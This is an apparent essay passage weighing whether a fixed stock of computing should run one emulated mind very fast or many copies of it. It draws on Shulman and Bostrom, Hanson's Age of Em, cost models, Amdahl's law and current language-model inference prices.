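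Sharing a vote is fairer than it sounds if Ruth agreed to it before the copying, because every copy will remember agreeing, whereas no child remembers agreeing to the circumstances of its birth. But after twenty years, a copy with her own career and friends would still have a thousandth of a vote, and her memory of agreeing would not be a good justification. The law could give copies full votes once they had diverged enough, but then people would make copies that diverged just enough to qualify. Waiting a fixed number of years would be harder to cheat, though it would only delay the problem. If the operator copied Ruth without asking, none of the copies would remember agreeing. A bond or a quota seems better because it restricts whoever makes the copies and leaves the copies with full rights.

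Stipends raise the same problem. Suppose a public fund can pay for 1,000 subjective years of computing per calendar year, and Ruth and another emulation, Sam, are the only minds entitled to it. The fund could give every mind the same amount of computing, or enough computing for the same amount of subjective time:

| Situation | Equal computing | Equal subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Sam have the same design | 500 years each | 500 years each |
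| Sam needs four times as much computing | Ruth 500, Sam 125 | 200 years each |
| Same design, but Ruth makes 998 copies | 1 year each | 1 year each |

Shulman and Bostrom worry that as digital minds multiplied, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to live. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* answers that equality doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get and few people call this unfair. By that reasoning, equal subjective time is the better rule when Sam is expensive to run through no fault of his own, though it reduces the total from 625 years to 400.

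In the last row, neither rule stops Ruth from taking 499 of Sam's 500 years by copying herself, and his best response is to copy himself too. She couldn't have taken those years by asking for more speed, because each rule gives a single mind a fixed share regardless of how fast it wants to think.

Equal subjective time could also mean an equal total over a whole life. Suppose everyone is entitled to eighty subjective years. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed uses this up in about 29 calendar days, while a copy who stops after a week has had very little of it. Shulman and Bostrom think that short-lived copies might have an especially strong claim to more life, because they die young when they could have lived long, as others do. They expect such deaths to be common if companies keep erasing old minds to make room for more profitable ones.

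Whether the copy died young depends on whether she was a new person. If she was, she lived for a week and had nearly all of her eighty years ahead of her. If she was another instance of Ruth, Ruth had already lived for thirty years and may still be alive on another machine. So it is hard to argue both that the copies' years belong to Ruth and that each copy has a new person's claim to a full life.

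A lifetime allowance also creates a loophole. If copying restarted the count, Ruth could copy herself every eighty years and in effect live forever on publicly funded computing. Even if the thirty years she has used counted against each copy's allowance, 999 copies would still be entitled to fifty more years each, which would use all the fund's computing for about fifty calendar years.

The simplest way to protect the fund is to make Ruth support her copies from her own share. She could then use her 500 years per calendar year to live at 500 times normal speed or to run 499 copies beside her at normal speed, and Sam would keep his 500 either way. She could also make so many copies that none had much of a life, which is the reason to require a bond.

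### Dividing the computers under moral uncertainty

An allocator who doesn't know which theory is right could try to maximise expected value. Suppose she gives probability p to the strict person-affecting view, with copies as new people, and 1 − p to the total view, and measures both in the same units. A year for Ruth counts as 1 on either view. The same hardware supports r years for copies, which count for r on the total view and nothing on the strict one, so copying is better when

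(1 − p) × r > 1.

At even odds, copying is better only if the hardware can support more than twice as many years for copies as for Ruth. But if it could support a million times as many, copying would be better even for someone 99.999% sure that the strict view was right. And because the sums are linear, the allocator should always give everything to either Ruth or the copies. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty have consequences like these, but they find it more plausible that we should set some resources aside for those who already exist.

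"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies for dividing the world's resources: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By a total utilitarian's standards, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be a fortune. The third policy therefore does well by both standards, and people with different values could agree on it in advance.

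The forum post notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain where the 90% comes from. They presumably think that extra wealth does people less and less good. The post adds that Bostrom has elsewhere suggested future people might find new ways to turn vast resources into well-being, in which case accepting a small share would be a much larger sacrifice.

Speed is one such way, so the compromise doesn't transfer easily to Ruth. With 0.01% of the hardware in the standard comparison, she would run at a tenth of normal speed. If there were ten thousand times as much hardware, 0.01% of it would run her at a thousand times normal speed. But Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from speed to be nearly proportional to hardware until speeds approach the limits of technology. Below those limits, a mind with 0.01% of the hardware would get about 0.01% of the benefit it could have had, rather than 90%.

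A compromise works much better if Ruth's later years are worth less to her than her earlier ones. Suppose again that w years are worth 100 × (1 − e^(−w/100)) to whoever lives them. If the operator gave Ruth a fifth of the hardware and used the rest for 800 copies, she would get 86% of the welfare that the full speed-up would have given her, and total welfare would be 89% of what a thousand minds at normal speed would have.

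Timing can also help. Bostrom and Shulman note that on total views, it doesn't matter when or where good things happen, so any influence these views have could mostly affect distant galaxies in the far future. On a smaller scale, the operator could speed Ruth up now and run the copies in later years. This works only if the hardware lasts and somebody keeps the promise to run them.

Shulman and Bostrom think keeping such promises is harder than finding a division that everyone can accept. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. Copies made after Ruth agreed to a division would at least remember agreeing to it, but each of them could still gain by voting to take back her share.

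## What a fixed stock of computers can buy

Most of the comparisons so far have assumed that one mind at a thousand times normal speed needs the same hardware as a thousand copies at normal speed.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which emulations do most of the work. Because employers can copy good workers cheaply, competition pushes nearly all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware. In such an economy, the price of speed largely determines how fast emulations live.

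### Who runs fast and who runs slowly

Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed over a huge range, from a millionth of normal speed to a million times normal speed or more. This is plausible because brains are very parallel and neurons are much slower than electronic circuits, so at normal speed one circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the mind's speed, an engineer can use twice as many circuits and give each half as many neurons. Once the work can't be divided any further, each extra bit of speed costs more than the last, until no amount of money can make the mind faster.

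Hanson estimates that emulations will typically run at about a thousand times normal speed, which balances two pressures. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, so slower workers would see their jobs change before their careers were over. At s = 1,000, a fifty-year career takes eighteen days. But faster workers would have trouble meeting people across town. Hanson calculates that to meet comfortably in virtual reality, emulations have to be within 15 kilometres of each other at s = 1,000 and within 15 metres at a million times normal speed.

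Managers would run faster than the people they manage, because a fast manager can coordinate more tasks and supervise more people. Programmers would run fast too. Hanson imagines one very fast developer spending a subjective lifetime on a piece of software, without having to explain it to anyone else. Speeds would cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times the one below, and a higher level would mean higher status. Leisure would usually run faster than work too; at a thousand times normal speed, a two-week holiday would keep a worker away from the office for twenty minutes.

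Retired emulations, whose minds have grown too inflexible to compete, could run very slowly. A retiree at a thousandth of normal speed costs about a millionth as much to run as when she worked at a thousand times normal speed. As long as cost is proportional to speed, her money buys the same number of subjective years at either speed. Running slowly means she lives them later, and Hanson points out that she may not live many of them if her civilisation collapses first.

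Slowing an emulation down saves money only up to a point. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post for the research project AI Impacts, explains the limit with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to store the contents of a brain. Halving a mind's speed therefore nearly halves its cost when computing is most of the expense, but saves almost nothing when memory is. The slowest worthwhile speed is roughly the one at which computing and memory cost the same.

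Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity to put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of normal speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A mind that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have lived for a little over a year. The range spans eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate assumes that memory and computing will keep getting cheaper at similar rates. If welfare depended on clock time, slowing minds down would keep increasing total welfare until about this speed.

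### Energy, waiting and distance

Making a chip switch faster usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage. If voltage had to rise in proportion to speed, a chip running twice as fast would use eight times the power to do twice as much work in the same time. Hanson's proportional cost can still hold if the operator adds more chips instead of running the same ones faster.

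Adding chips only helps with work that they can share. Suppose a fraction f of the work can be split evenly among n processors, and the rest has to happen one step at a time. The speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n),

a formula known as Amdahl's law. If f is 99.9%, a thousand processors make the program only about 500 times faster. It takes about 9,000 processors to make it 900 times faster, and no number of them can make it a thousand times faster. A thousand copies don't have this problem, since each can have a processor to itself and none has to wait for the others.

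Nobody knows what f would be for an emulation, but there are reasons to think it is very close to 1. A brain has no central processor that everything else has to wait for. Its signals also travel at only tens of metres per second or less, so an engineer could cut the model into small cubes that each exchange signals only with their neighbours. But smaller cubes have more surface for their volume. Cutting the brain into a thousand times as many cubes makes each one ten times narrower, so about ten times as much traffic crosses the boundaries for every neuron inside. If the cubes are small enough, the chips will spend more time passing signals between them than computing those signals.

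Distance inside the machine also limits how fast a mind can run. At ten metres per second, a nerve signal takes ten milliseconds to cross ten centimetres of brain. A machine running at a million times normal speed has ten nanoseconds for the same crossing, and light travels only three metres in that time. If the machine used as much energy per subjective second as a brain does, about 20 joules, it would have to shed 20 megawatts of heat from a space the size of a small room. Hanson expects emulations to use far less energy than that, but he also expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of their cities. At a thousand times normal speed, by the same reasoning, the machine could be three kilometres across, so distance is not much of an obstacle to the fast mind in the standard comparison.

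### The cheapest speed

Suppose that running a mind at speed s costs

a × s^α + m

per calendar year. The first term is the cost of processing, where a is the cost at normal speed and α measures how steeply it rises. The second term, m, covers memory and anything else that costs the same at every speed. The mind lives through s subjective years in a calendar year, so each of them costs

a × s^(α−1) + m/s.

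If α is 1, this is a + m/s, which keeps falling towards a as the mind speeds up. Faster is always cheaper, because the mind needs its memory for less time to live through the same number of years. If α is greater than 1, speeding up makes processing dearer per subjective year while it makes memory cheaper, and the total is lowest where

s^α = m / (a(α − 1)).

For example, let α = 2, a = 1 and m = 10,000. The best speed is then 100, at which a mind costs 20,000 a year. An operator with a budget of 2,000,000 could choose any of these:

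| Speed | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Subjective years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | about 200 | about 200 |
| 50 | 12,500 | 160 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 100,000 | 20 | 6,000 |
| about 1,411 | 2,000,000 | 1 | about 1,411 |

A hundred minds at a hundred times normal speed get about seven times as many subjective years as the single fast mind and fifty times as many as the minds at normal speed. Nearly all the money goes to processing for the single fast mind, and to memory for the minds at normal speed. The speed doesn't need to be exactly right, since half the best speed still gives 80% of the maximum subjective years.

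When α is 2, the best speed is the one at which processing and memory cost the same. Hanson makes a prediction of the same form, that emulations will spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. He expects them to run on reversible hardware, which loses energy per operation roughly in proportion to its speed. A machine's energy bill therefore rises roughly with the square of its speed while its rent stays fixed, so each operation costs least at the speed where the two are equal.

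For the standard comparison, with α still at 2, one mind at a thousand times normal speed costs the same as a thousand copies if m is 1,000 times a. The fast mind is cheaper if m is higher, and the copies are cheaper if m is lower. When the two plans tie, about 32 minds at 32 times normal speed would get the thousand years for about a sixteenth of the cost.

The memory cost in the example is deliberately large. Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed implies that m is only about a ten-billionth of a. If α is 1, as he thinks it is over most of the range, speeding a mind up a thousandfold then saves less than a ten-billionth of the cost of each subjective year, so the two plans would cost practically the same.

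Memory requires so little hardware that it matters much less than a small departure from proportionality between a mind's speed and the hardware it needs. If α were 1.1 all the way from normal speed to a thousand times normal speed, the fast mind would need twice as much hardware as the copies. If α were 1.5, it would need about 32 times as much. An allocator dividing hardware between speeding Ruth up and copying her needs this ratio to work out how many years the copies could have for each extra year of Ruth's.

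Other fixed costs could raise m again. If the law required an annual inspection or a large bond for every mind, these costs would be paid a thousand times for a thousand copies but only once for a single fast mind. Rules meant to discourage mass copying would therefore make speed cheaper relative to copying.

An operator who can't trade hardware has to treat processing and memory as separate limits. If the machines have enough processing power to run a thousand minds at normal speed but enough memory for only fifty, the operator can't run a thousand copies. The operator could instead run fifty minds at twenty times normal speed, or fewer minds even faster.

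### Many requests or one fast one

No human emulation exists, so nobody has measured the cost of one. But companies sell the same language model at different speeds, which shows what speed and additional copies cost on present chips, whether or not the models have any experience.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each one, the chips have to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, out of memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case, a single chip with short texts. Let W be the number of weights, p the number of bytes each takes up, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. The time needed to give every request its next token is

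max(pW/B, 2Wb/C).

The first quantity is the time the chip takes to read the weights, and the second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. Only the arithmetic time grows with the number of requests, b, and it equals the reading time when b = pC/(2B). Until then, adding requests delays no one and reduces the chip time used per request.

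In the ideal case, an Nvidia H100 chip could serve about 300 users at once as fast as it serves one, assuming two bytes per weight and the manufacturer's figures. A model with eight billion weights could write about 200 tokens a second for each of them.

Larger systems behave similarly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates speeds for a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. Before allowing for the inefficiencies of real hardware, a single user would get about 1,150 tokens a second, and 870 simultaneous users would get about 770 each. Each user loses a third of their speed, but the rack's total output rises about 580-fold. Beyond about 870 users, total output stops growing and each user only gets slower. Each conversation also needs some work that can't be shared with the others, so when the text that users send grows from 8,000 tokens to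 25,000, that threshold falls to about 130 users.

Making a single request faster is much harder. An engineer can spread the weights over more chips so that each has less to read, but the chips then have to combine their results several times in each of the model's dozens of layers. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but the delays add up and grow with the number of chips. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, reaches a top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips, only about ten times as fast as a single chip would be if it had enough memory. Adding more chips would slow the model down.

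A more detailed version includes more realistic delays, compressed weights and a smaller model that drafts text for the larger one to check. Its top speed is 189 tokens a second, using 24 chips for one request. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $70 per million tokens. A setup that Erdil calculates to be efficient serves 136 requests together at 107 tokens a second each, for $0.27 per million. A sensible company would let other customers share the fast setup, so nobody would have to pay $70, but the comparison shows how much of the saving comes from sharing.

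Faster memory doesn't remove the limit either. Groq's chips can read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, but Erdil found that services running on them were generally only two or three times as fast as the quickest service on Nvidia chips.

### What companies charge for speed

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers can pay more to get the same model, with the same abilities, at up to 2.5 times the speed. The table combines Anthropic's prices, including the discounted batch rate in its *Pricing*, with those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Batch customers agree to wait for their results.

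| Model and service | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch | $10 | 100 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, standard | $20 | 50 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $40 | 25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | $20 | 50 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $40 | 25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast | $80 | 12.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 8.3 million |
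| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast from March 2027 | $240 | 4.2 million |

When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it advertised up to fourteen times the standard speed, or 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) credits the speed to hardware from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer.

If prices followed costs, we could calculate α from the table. Anthropic's customers pay twice as much per token for 2.5 times the speed, which corresponds to an α of about 1.8. If the same relation still held at a thousandfold speed-up, which these chips almost certainly couldn't deliver, each token would cost about 186 times the standard price.

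But prices are a poor guide to costs. When Anthropic first offered a fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. That would make α about 3. The price of Ultrafast will double on 1 March, but the cost of providing it is very unlikely to double that day. Still, the prices make it fairly clear that speed is expensive and that waiting saves money. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for up to eight hours, presumably because it can run them when its chips are less busy.

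### From chatbots to emulations

Language models need less hardware because every conversation shares the same weights. Fresh copies of Ruth would share almost everything too, but a brain learns by changing its connections. As the copies had different experiences, their connections would diverge, and the chips would have to read more and more of each copy separately. An operator could store one Ruth and a list of changes for each copy, but the lists would keep growing. Each copy would therefore need the least hardware when the copies were most alike, which is also when it is most doubtful whether each one adds anything of value.

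Giving each copy its own machine would remove Shiller's doubt about how many minds a cluster contains, but the operator would lose most of the discount.

Other hardware could reverse the advantage and make the fast mind far cheaper than the copies. In the Heidelberg BrainScaleS-2 chips, whose default speed is s = 1,000, each neuron has its own circuit, so many minds cannot share a central store of weights. If someone built a whole mind this way, the fast mind would need one set of circuits. A thousand copies would need a thousand sets, and running them at normal speed would leave nearly all their capacity unused.

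The language-model services on sale also differ in speed by at most a factor of about fourteen, not a thousand. They are good evidence that α can be well above 1 on chips that keep model weights in separate memory, but not evidence of what α would be on a machine designed for emulations, which is what Hanson's estimate is about.

### Fast workers and large teams

The plan that gives minds the most subjective years may not get the most work done. Two people who are equally happy for a year add equal welfare even if one writes software and the other lies on a beach, but the software can help pay for the computers.

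Splitting a job among many workers takes time. Suppose each of n copies has to spend a fraction c of her working time on each of her colleagues, explaining what she has done and finding out what they have done. The team's output, measured in workers, is

n × (1 − c(n − 1)).

If c is 0.1%, a thousand copies spend 99.9% of their time coordinating with one another and together get as much done as one person working alone. Five hundred copies get as much done as about 250 people, but a single mind at a thousand times normal speed gets as much done as a thousand. Fred, a fast programmer who wrote every part of a program himself, doesn't have to spend time coordinating the work with anyone else.

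Real organisations avoid most of this by organising work so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, in the company's tests, the model could coordinate hundreds and sometimes more than a thousand subagents, which are separate AI workers that each take on part of a job. In the worked budget, a hundred minds at a hundred times normal speed would have to lose about 86% of their time to coordination before the single mind at 1,411 times normal speed got more done.

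Copies are also better at jobs that don't depend on each other. They can specialise, whereas one fast worker has to keep switching between tasks and stay good at all of them. Hanson expects slower emulations to do fewer tasks but do them better.

Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the time a worker spends waiting for other things. Suppose an AI agent spends a tenth of its time waiting for web pages to load and programs to run. If it produced text fourteen times faster, Amdahl's law implies that it would finish its tasks only about six times faster. Even if it produced text instantly, it would finish them only ten times faster. Similarly, Hanson doesn't expect the speed of emulations to increase economic growth much in itself. He expects more of the growth to come from factories that could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines, which is an effect of copying.

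It is often best to run one mind fast first and then copy it. Suppose a job takes ten years to learn. A thousand untrained copies running at normal speed would still be learning it after a year. One mind running a thousand times faster could learn it in under four days. The operator could then make a thousand copies of her and run them at normal speed for the rest of the year. Her training would use 1% of the thousand subjective years that the computers can provide in that year.

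Hanson expects employers to take this much further. In his economy, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when they finish a task, often after a subjective hour. They cost a half to a third as much as workers who need evenings and holidays, though whatever they learn is usually lost. A thousand subjective years of spurs would get a great deal done but include almost no time off. Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist, but an operator who cares about welfare can't assume that the cheapest way to get work done also gives the workers good experiences.

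She can't ignore output either if the minds have to pay for their own hardware. If speeding up one manager lets her earn enough to rent hardware for three more minds like her, the group gets more subjective years than it could from any division of the original hardware. The minds she supports could then run at whatever speed suited them.
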